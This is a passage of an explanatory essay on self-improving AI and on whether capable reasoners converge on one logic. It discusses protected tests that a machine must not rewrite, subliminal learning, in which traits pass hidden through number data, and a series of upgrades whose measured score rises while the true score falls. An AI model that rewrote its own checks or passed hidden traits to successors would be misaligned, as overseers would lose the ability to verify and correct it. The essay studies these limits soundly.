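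The guarantee holds only if the machine can't rewrite the test, its data or the record of how much risk it has used. Wu and colleagues therefore put these in a protected layer, so every successor inherits the builder's standard of improvement.

### A learning rule found by a machine

Neither of these machines replaced the rule by which a network learns. In reinforcement learning, this rule turns experience into adjustments to the network, and researchers have usually written it by hand. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a machine to search for a better rule. Many agents learned to play games while a separate network determined how they adjusted themselves. The search then altered that network to make the agents learn better.

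According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the resulting rule beat earlier hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. It also worked on games outside the search, such as the dungeon game NetHack. Searching over a wider range of games produced a better rule. Google DeepMind's *disco rl* reports that agents using the rule make a new kind of prediction, which picks up signs of coming events such as large rewards.

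A machine thus took over part of the designer's work, though people still set up the search and chose the games whose scores defined success. A learning rule can affect how a network generalises, though it doesn't determine which conclusions follow from which premises. A series of machines that each found the next one's learning rule might therefore gradually start to generalise in ways their first designer never intended.

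### How a successor could inherit a habit of reasoning

Some language models accepted an invalid argument about whether Fido was in the house. A successor could pick up a habit like this in several ways:

- Through code, if the program around the model tells it to use that pattern of argument.
- Through training data, if the successor learns from arguments that the older model wrote.
- Through weights, the numbers on a network's connections, if developers start with a copy of the older network.
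- Through tests, if the older model marks the successor's answers and rewards it for accepting the argument.
- Through goals, if the successor inherits aims that rarely lead it to problems where the mistake matters, so that nothing corrects it.

Developers can look for bad arguments in the training data and remove them, but that may not be enough.

### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a "student", another copy of the same base model, on the remaining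 lists. The student has never received the instruction about cats, but after this training it may name the cat as its favourite animal.

One proposed explanation, from Zur and colleagues, is that training a network to write certain numbers more often unavoidably makes some unrelated words more likely too. This would help explain why it matters that the teacher and student share a base model, since another network might link the same numbers to different words.

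Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in the openly available models they tested. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the network, using a common method called LoRA that takes less computation, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13 per cent when there were none, compared with about 9 per cent before training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models. Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation applies to those models, because OpenAI does not publish how it trains them for customers.

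These experiments show that a model can inherit a disposition that its developers would not find by reading the training data, but not that it can inherit a logic. A model that favors cats and one that favors wolves can draw the same conclusions from any set of premises. A tendency to accept a particular fallacy is also a disposition, so it might spread in the same way, and researchers could test this with a teacher model that reasons badly. Even if it did spread, the student model would have inherited an existing mistake rather than a new logic.

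### How much AI research machines now do

These forms of inheritance matter more as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic says Claude now writes most of the company's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code is now the bottleneck, while The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher figure in its title. Neither figure measures Claude's share of the research, since a person may decide what to build and have the model write the code.

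Public tests measure some research skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later their scores had nearly reached the maximum.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where AI makes research far more efficient but humans keep control of the direction of that research. A model that leads a research project can still make many smaller choices about what to try and what to measure, and its successor may inherit the results of those choices.

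### Why no automatic test is perfect

A self-improving system needs a way to decide which successors to accept. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no program can always make this decision correctly.

They use a very simple measure of quality. A program's score is 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and prints 1. Otherwise its score is 0. Let V be a test that compares an old program p with a proposed replacement q. V must always finish, and it should accept q if q scores higher than p and reject it otherwise. No such test exists:

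1. Suppose that V is such a test, and let p be a program that prints 0 and stops. Its score is 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs V on p and on q's own text. If V accepts q, then q prints 0. If V rejects q, then q prints 1. A theorem by the American logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can use its own text in this way.
3. If V accepts q, then q prints 0 and scores 0. V has accepted a program that is no better than p.
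4. If V rejects q, then q prints 1 and scores 1. V has rejected a real improvement.
5. V always finishes with one answer or the other, so it is wrong about q.

The program q uses the same trick as the program D, which does the opposite of whatever the halting predictor H predicts. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result, and that the mathematical tools are old. They apply these tools to self-improving systems and give an explicit example of a successor that is good only if the test rejects it. The argument also works for any other measure of quality that depends only on what a program does and ranks at least one program above another.

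A test for proposed changes can err by accepting a bad change or missing a good one. It can easily avoid one of these mistakes by rejecting every change or accepting every change. A test that requires a proof of improvement, as the original Gödel machine does, can avoid accepting bad changes, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many good ones.

Adding randomness doesn't help. Suppose a test used coin flips and gave the right answer at least two-thirds of the time for every pair of programs. A longer program could try every possible sequence of flips and give the most common answer, which would make it a perfect test, and the theorem rules that out. Keeping V secret might stop someone from writing q, but V would still give the wrong answer for q.

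Moser and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply to tests that consult a person, because they do not assume that human judgement is a program. Lucas and his critics argued about whether a program could be equivalent to a human mind. If some program could reproduce a reviewer's verdicts on every possible successor, the theorem would apply to the reviewer as well.

### How a series of upgrades can make a program worse

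Practical tests have time limits, which make a perfect test possible in a weaker sense. Suppose a program now scores 1 only if it prints 1 within a fixed number of steps, and the machine considers only a limited list of candidates. The test can run each candidate for that many steps and compare the scores. The program q is no longer a counterexample, because it would have to run the whole test itself, which takes longer than the time limit, so it scores 0 and the test correctly rejects it.

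But a program's score within the time limit can differ from what it could do with more time. Moser and colleagues construct a series of upgrades in which the measured score rises at every step while the true score falls. With six tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Never solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
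| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each upgrade makes the program faster at one task and unable to do another. All three upgrades pass the test, and the program can finally solve only half the tasks it could at first. No program in the series tries to fool the test. The builder could discover the loss by occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit.

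A machine's reasoning could get worse in the same way if each successor replaced slow, careful derivations with quick guesses that were usually right. The Darwin Gödel Machine also had time limits, but the gains made by the agent it developed on SWE-bench carried over to a separate benchmark, where that agent solved 28.9 per cent of the tasks, compared with 14.2 per cent for the first agent.

### How a learner can become too flexible

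Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe a different danger in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. For example, a learner might separate two groups of points by drawing a curve between them, adding bends to the curve whenever this improves the fit. With enough bends, the curve can separate any points perfectly, even if they were grouped at random, so a perfect fit gives no reason to trust the learner's predictions about new points.

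A standard guarantee of successful learning provably survives self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on how flexible the machine can become across all the versions it might reach. One proposed safeguard is to accept a change only if it improves performance by some margin on separate data and keeps the learner under a set limit of flexibility. Every learner needs an inductive bias, and a series of learners that redesign themselves must share some bias to keep this guarantee.

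### What self-revision cannot add

In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) asks whether a machine could escape the limits of computability by rewriting itself. Lu assumes that a program with access to everything the machine can consult, such as a database or a human teacher, could carry out every step of the machine's development, including each rewrite and each choice between successors. Under this assumption, Lu shows that if the evolving machine answers every case of some yes-or-no problem correctly, a single fixed program with the same access could do so too.

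The fixed program simulates the whole process. It runs the first version of the machine, makes each rewrite when the machine would, and runs the resulting version, until some version gives an answer. This works even if the machine rewrites its tests or the procedure it uses to make rewrites, because the simulation includes those changes. So a machine that can consult only computable sources can never determine for every program whether it stops, however often the machine rewrites itself.

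The simulation has to include the choice between successors. For example, one program might always print "yes" and another always print "no". For any yes-or-no question, one of them gives the right answer, but picking that program amounts to answering the question. If something outside the machine makes the choice, it counts as another resource, and A has to include it.

This does not limit practical progress, because computability does not depend on time or memory. A program that solves a problem in a second is equal, in Lu's sense, to one that needs a billion years. His example is a machine that stores more and more answers in a table. It can keep getting faster at a growing range of questions without ever solving a previously uncomputable problem.

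The result also does not require a successor to keep its builder's logic. A self-revising machine could switch from classical logic to Belnap's, or to one nobody has thought of yet, without exceeding Lu's limit.

### What a successor has to inherit

If a successor is also a program and has no new outside source to consult, it is subject to the same limits on what is computable as its predecessor. It also cannot have a perfect automatic test for its own successors.

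Much of what current systems pass on to their successors consists of working practices. Zhang and colleagues kept the language model fixed because training a new one takes so much computing, and they suggest that later versions could rewrite their own training program and selection rules. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can already edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Oh and colleagues replaced the hand-written learning rule.

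Builders have better reasons to keep control of tests and aims. Wu and colleagues' guarantee depends on a protected test, and a company that lets a machine redefine success may not like the result. A builder could still let the machine replace the test. The machine would presumably use the old test to choose the first new one, so the builder's standard would have some influence on that choice. After ten replacements, though, the test might have little in common with the builder's original.

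## Whether capable reasoners would converge on one logic

Machines that keep replacing their own tests would still have to solve problems in the same world, and many problems have right and wrong answers. This might push any capable reasoner towards the same logic.

### Three kinds of convergence

The claim that capable reasoners would converge on one logic could mean that they would agree about which arguments are valid, that they would use the same rules of inference, or that they would share methods and concepts, such as counting or dividing the world into objects.

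Two reasoners can share one of these without the others. Suppose Ann and Ben check the argument "A or B; not A; so B". Ann tries all four combinations of true and false for A and B, and finds none that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Ben instead builds a proof out of small steps such as modus ponens. If Ben has a suitable set of rules, he and Ann will reach the same verdict on every argument that depends only on "and", "or", "not" and "if", even though they use different rules. A classical mathematician and an intuitionist, by contrast, share most of their concepts and methods but disagree about whether some arguments are valid.

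### Minsky's argument from scarcity

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people could probably talk to aliens because both would think in similar ways.

Every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials. If a scene has 50 features, each present or absent, there are about a quadrillion possible combinations. A creature that remembered only whole scenes could rarely use its memories, because it would almost never meet the same scene twice. If it divided scenes into objects, it could apply what it learned about one river to the next. Minsky thought that aliens would, for similar reasons, need symbols for causes and goals and would break hard problems into easier ones, though he saw no way to prove this.

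Minsky's other reason is that simple ideas are scarce, so different minds that start by trying simple ideas will find the same ones. He and his student Daniel Bobrow tested this by listing Turing machines in order, starting with those with the fewest rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input and most soon got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all did the same thing, repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. Minsky took this to be the beginning of counting.

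Minsky also argued that nobody can change arithmetic only slightly. If 139 and 145 were the same number, subtracting 139 from each would make 0 and 6 the same, and 4 + 5 would equal 3 as well as 9. A shepherd who counted this way could lose six sheep without noticing. He concluded that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or "unthinkably complicated and arbitrary".

That claim is too strong, because the new system is arithmetic on a six-hour clock, which is simple and often useful. But he could say that nothing equally simple does the same job of counting sheep.

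Another of his examples supports his argument better than he realized. As a schoolboy he tried to invent numbers with three signs instead of plus and minus, and he concluded that there were none. But the three signs can be treated as three directions on a flat surface, 120 degrees apart, so that one step in each direction leads back to the start. With a suitable rule for multiplication, this gives the complex numbers in an unusual notation, so an attempt to invent a new arithmetic would have produced one that mathematicians already had.

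The evidence from small machines is thin, however. Minsky used one notation for programs, and another would have put different machines at the top of the list. The invariance theorem says that program lengths in two notations differ by at most a constant, but that constant could easily be larger than the length of any of these tiny programs. Minsky also cited Lenat's program AM, whose success may have depended on its being written in Lisp. He called his own arguments "very weak" and expected complicated ideas to have many alternatives.

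If he was right, capable minds would share some concepts, but the experiment included no inferences, since a machine that keeps making a string longer doesn't conclude anything from premises. Shared arithmetic would still produce some agreement about logic. Anyone who can divide can check whether 91 is prime, so classical and intuitionist mathematicians agree that it either is or isn't. They disagree about some claims that cover infinitely many numbers, and being able to count doesn't settle those disagreements.

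The argument also applies only to things that solve problems. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram imagines a planet covered in swirling patterns, seen from a spacecraft. He holds that these patterns could be as computationally sophisticated as anything on Earth, and that we could call them an alien intelligence. Minsky refused to call storms and streams intelligent because they don't seem to solve problems. Even if Wolfram is right about the patterns, they have no goals to reach with limited resources, so nothing pushes them towards our concepts.

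### Whether evolution would select for correct logic

In *Are logical inferences hardwired into our brains?*, the philosopher Alexander George (2005) suggests how natural selection might also favour one logic. Someone who believes "if a tiger is nearby, it's best to run" and "a tiger is nearby", but doesn't conclude that it's best to run, is less likely to have children. George warns that this story doesn't justify the inference, called modus ponens, because he assumed that it was correct when he told the story.

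William Cooper's *The Evolution of Reason* (2001) claims that logic is a branch of biology and that its laws follow from the theory of natural selection. If so, creatures that evolved under different conditions might have different laws of logic, which could count against convergence. The claim is also open to Frege's objection that a law of logic isn't a fact about any population.

Even without Cooper's theory, evolution might explain why people reason well. Schechter, in *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, describes an animal that believes a predator is in one of two groves. If it learns that the predator isn't in the first, it should conclude that the predator is in the second. Logical concepts are also useful, since someone looking for water who believes that a glass contains water or vodka has reason to sniff it before drinking. A creature could do without "or" by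 having a separate concept for each combination, such as "blue-or-green", but it would need many more of these every time it learned a new colour. A single general "or" avoids this, which is the sort of economy Minsky had in mind.

The main objection, which Schechter credits to Stephen Stich, is that selection rewards beliefs for being useful, and useful beliefs need not be true. Suppose that when the grass rustles there is a 5 per cent chance of a predator. Running away costs an animal 1 unit of energy, and being caught costs the equivalent of 100. If it stays, its expected loss is

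0.05 × 100 = 5

so it should run. An animal that always inferred "there is a predator" from "the grass is rustling" would be wrong 19 times out of 20, and would still do better than one that waited for proof.

Schechter sets out this objection to answer it. He accepts that quick reactions can be useful and unreliable, but deduction is slow and works for any subject. It seems better suited to long-term planning, where there is time to think and mistakes have serious consequences. A rule that worked for predators but failed for geology would also be more complicated, because it would need extra conditions. Rules that work for every subject could therefore be a side effect of selection for rules that take little mental effort and give true conclusions about everyday matters. He claims only that this could have happened.

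This is a good answer to Stich, but it doesn't show that other creatures would end up with our logic. Schechter assumes that classical logic is at least roughly correct and asks how people could have come to reason by it. His point about extra conditions doesn't favour classical logic over intuitionistic logic, because an intuitionist leaves out a classical principle instead of adding exceptions to it. She would also reach the same conclusions as a classical reasoner about predators and glasses of water, since she can check where they are.

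Selection might even favour different logics in different places. Belnap's four-valued logic lacks disjunctive syllogism, so an animal that reasoned by it couldn't rule out one of two groves and conclude that the predator was in the other. This would put it at a disadvantage if its information was reliable, but if its neighbours kept giving contradictory warnings, it might do better than an animal that trusted disjunctive syllogism.

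### The bettor who loses either way

Another argument for convergence is that bad reasoners can be exploited. The best-known version is the Dutch book argument about degrees of belief, which comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

Suppose Clara thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will rain tomorrow and also a 60 per cent chance that it won't. She considers 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p a fair price for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both:

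| | Clara pays | Clara receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It rains** | £1.20 | £1 | loses 20p |
| **It doesn't rain** | £1.20 | £1 | loses 20p |

If her two prices had been 40p, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for 80p and collected £1. Let p be her price for a ticket on A and q her price for a ticket on "not A". She is safe from both tricks only if

p + q = 1

The argument assumes that Clara is willing to buy or sell at her prices, cares about money in a simple way, and won't get suspicious. A machine that refused to bet with strangers would be hard to exploit, no matter how odd its beliefs were.

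It also assumes some logic. The table has two rows because either it rains or it doesn't, and never both. We conclude that Clara loses because she loses in each case and there are no other cases. Someone who doubted the law of excluded middle would ask why there isn't a third row.

That matters in practice for mathematics, though not for rain. Suppose one ticket pays £1 if somebody proves the twin prime conjecture by 2050, and another pays £1 if somebody refutes it by then. If nobody does either, neither ticket pays. A person who prices each ticket at 30p can't be made to lose for certain, because a bookmaker who buys both for 60p may get nothing back. The safe prices are now those that add up to at most £1.

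If one ticket pays £1 when some source has asserted a claim, and another pays £1 when some source has denied it, as in Belnap's logic, then both tickets may pay, or neither. Someone who trades them at any two prices from nothing to £1 therefore doesn't face a guaranteed loss.

A classical logician will object that these are bets on what people prove or report, not on a claim and its negation. But an intuitionist thinks we may assert a mathematical claim only when we can prove it, so she thinks a ticket should pay on proof. The threat of losing money can't settle this disagreement, because the bookmaker has to adopt some logic before anyone can tell whether Clara has lost.

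The Dutch book argument gives reasoners who already accept classical logic a reason to keep their probabilities consistent with it. They can still disagree about the weather, since one can give rain a 90 per cent chance and another 10 per cent without either being open to a set of bets that guarantees a loss. They can also use different rules or concepts to arrive at their probabilities.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

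These arguments concern reasoners in general, but there is also some evidence about whether neural networks become more alike as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and aims are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. On this hypothesis, pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and networks trained on either gradually learn a model of that world.

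A network represents each input as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a position in space. To compare a network that processes images with one that processes text, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in the image network and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model. If two of those captions belong to two of those pictures, the picture's score is 0.2. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 on average.

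Better language models tended to score higher, but the best score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is a strong similarity with some noise or a weak similarity with large differences unexplained. They also compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another.

They suggest that this happens because each new task rules out some ways of representing the world, so a network that can do many tasks has few options left. They also prove a result about a simplified world in which each event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Certain kinds of network would learn the same measure of how often two things, a and b, occur together:

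log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If thunder and lightning each occurred in 1 per cent of moments, they would coincide by chance in 0.01 per cent. If they coincided in 0.5 per cent, that would be 50 times the chance rate, and both networks would learn the logarithm of 50. Real data are messier because some ideas are easier to express in words than in images. The paper acknowledges that "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, is easy to write but hard to photograph.

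Good performance may not be enough to make networks alike, even in simple cases. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) studies a simplified network that mathematicians can analyse exactly. Two such networks can end up with perfectly matching representations, but most of the settings that minimise their errors don't produce a match. Something about training besides reducing errors would have to lead them to settings that do.

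### What remains after better measurements

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks often represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and longer lists can produce more accidental similarity. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers have more chances to match by accident.

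To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, and measured the similarity again. They repeated this many times and took the score that 95 per cent of the results didn't exceed, τ, as the new zero. If the original score is s and the maximum is 1, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. For instance, a score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

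They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language networks. On measures that compare the whole arrangement of positions, the trend towards greater similarity mostly disappeared. For one common measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the measure that counts shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched image networks more closely on which things are close together, but not on how far apart they are. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, Brbić says that what matters is "who is near whom". She and her colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, and say that it refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it.

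Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt even the agreement about neighbours. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, because there is nothing closer. With millions, an image network may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. As the collection grew to 15 million, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score was still far above chance, but the drop suggests that the networks share broad categories, such as cars and animals, and arrange the details differently. Pairs of networks that both processed images, or both processed text, didn't show this drop.

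### Why similar representations don't give a shared logic

Two systems can treat the same things as similar and still draw different conclusions from the same premises. Suppose two hospital computers store the same records in exactly the same form, including the contradictory entries about Mr Hill's allergy, but one reasons classically and the other by Belnap's logic. They would get a perfect score on any of these measures, yet the classical computer can prove from those entries that Mr Hill has diabetes and the other can't.

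According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the usual measures of similarity between representations can't distinguish a network that represents one thing from a network that represents something else that tends to occur with it. Even if two networks did converge on the same concept, it might not be a human one. Pierucci and colleagues point out that independently trained systems could share a distinction that people have no way to express.

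Most of these networks also learned from captions people wrote and photographs people took of things that interested them. This makes the networks' agreement weaker evidence, just as two students' matching answers are weaker evidence that the answer is right if both read it in the same textbook. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, and that everyone uses similar hardware, so networks could converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

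AlphaZero is somewhat better evidence, since researchers found many human chess concepts in a network that had never seen a human game. But people invented chess and gave AlphaZero its rules. To learn much about universality, researchers would need systems with different designs that learned from data no person had selected. They would also have to test which arguments those systems accept, as well as what the systems treat as similar.

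### Different methods for different problems

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts two views of intelligence. Realists think it is a single capacity that creatures and machines have to different degrees. Pluralists think there are many kinds of intelligence, each suited to a particular environment, and that nobody can rank them on one scale.

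One example is the desert ant, which keeps track of how far it has walked and in what direction. If it goes 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, it can return to its nest by walking 50 metres in a straight line. This works well in a desert without landmarks, but it would work badly in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal does better to remember what it passed. Limits on time, memory and energy can also change which method is best.

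A realist can reply that both animals are solving the same problem of finding a good route. Pluralists answer that the ant has no such problem in mind, and that only an outside observer would describe it that way. Even if they are right, the example is much stronger evidence against shared methods than against agreement about validity. Given the distances and directions, it follows by ordinary geometry that the nest is 50 metres away, and an animal that finds the nest by remembering a rock will end up in the same place.

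The same is true of rules that work without guaranteeing the truth. An animal that runs whenever the grass rustles needn't disagree with us about what follows from a rustle, since it may not care whether its rule guarantees the truth. Such examples show at most that some successful creatures would have no view about validity, and so would neither agree nor disagree with us about it.

So the meaning of "capable" matters. Oldenburg and colleagues admit that if every strategy that helps a creature survive counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. If we count only creatures that can prove theorems and correct their mistakes, convergence becomes more likely, but partly because we have chosen creatures that resemble us.

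Different hardware is a poor reason to expect a different logic. In *Xenology*, Freitas (1979) speculates that people may be predisposed to two-valued logic because their neurons either fire or don't, and that aliens whose neurons had three states might find our logic primitive. But PostgreSQL uses three-valued logic on two-valued circuits, and humans invented all the alternative logics he lists.

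### Which kind of convergence has the best support

Convergence is best supported for judgments of validity, though not for all of them. Reasoners who want guarantees, and who revise their beliefs for reasons, probably need the small core of rules that Boghossian and Wright describe, or something that serves the same purpose. They would also agree about what follows within a stated formal system, because checking a proof is mechanical. An intuitionist, a classical logician and an alien could all confirm that a line follows by the rules of Belnap's logic, whatever they thought of those rules.

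Some direct evidence supports shared methods and concepts, but it mostly concerns counting and broad categories. The ant, AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess concepts and the network that adds by trigonometry are evidence against them. The case for identical rules is the weakest of the three. Evolution, betting and training all reward results, and Ann and Ben always get the same results, so none of these pressures could favour either of them unless one method used fewer resources.

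Even the agreement about validity may not extend to the law of excluded middle. A classical mathematician and an intuitionist can disagree about that law even if both are excellent reasoners who build working bridges and avoid sets of bets that guarantee a loss.
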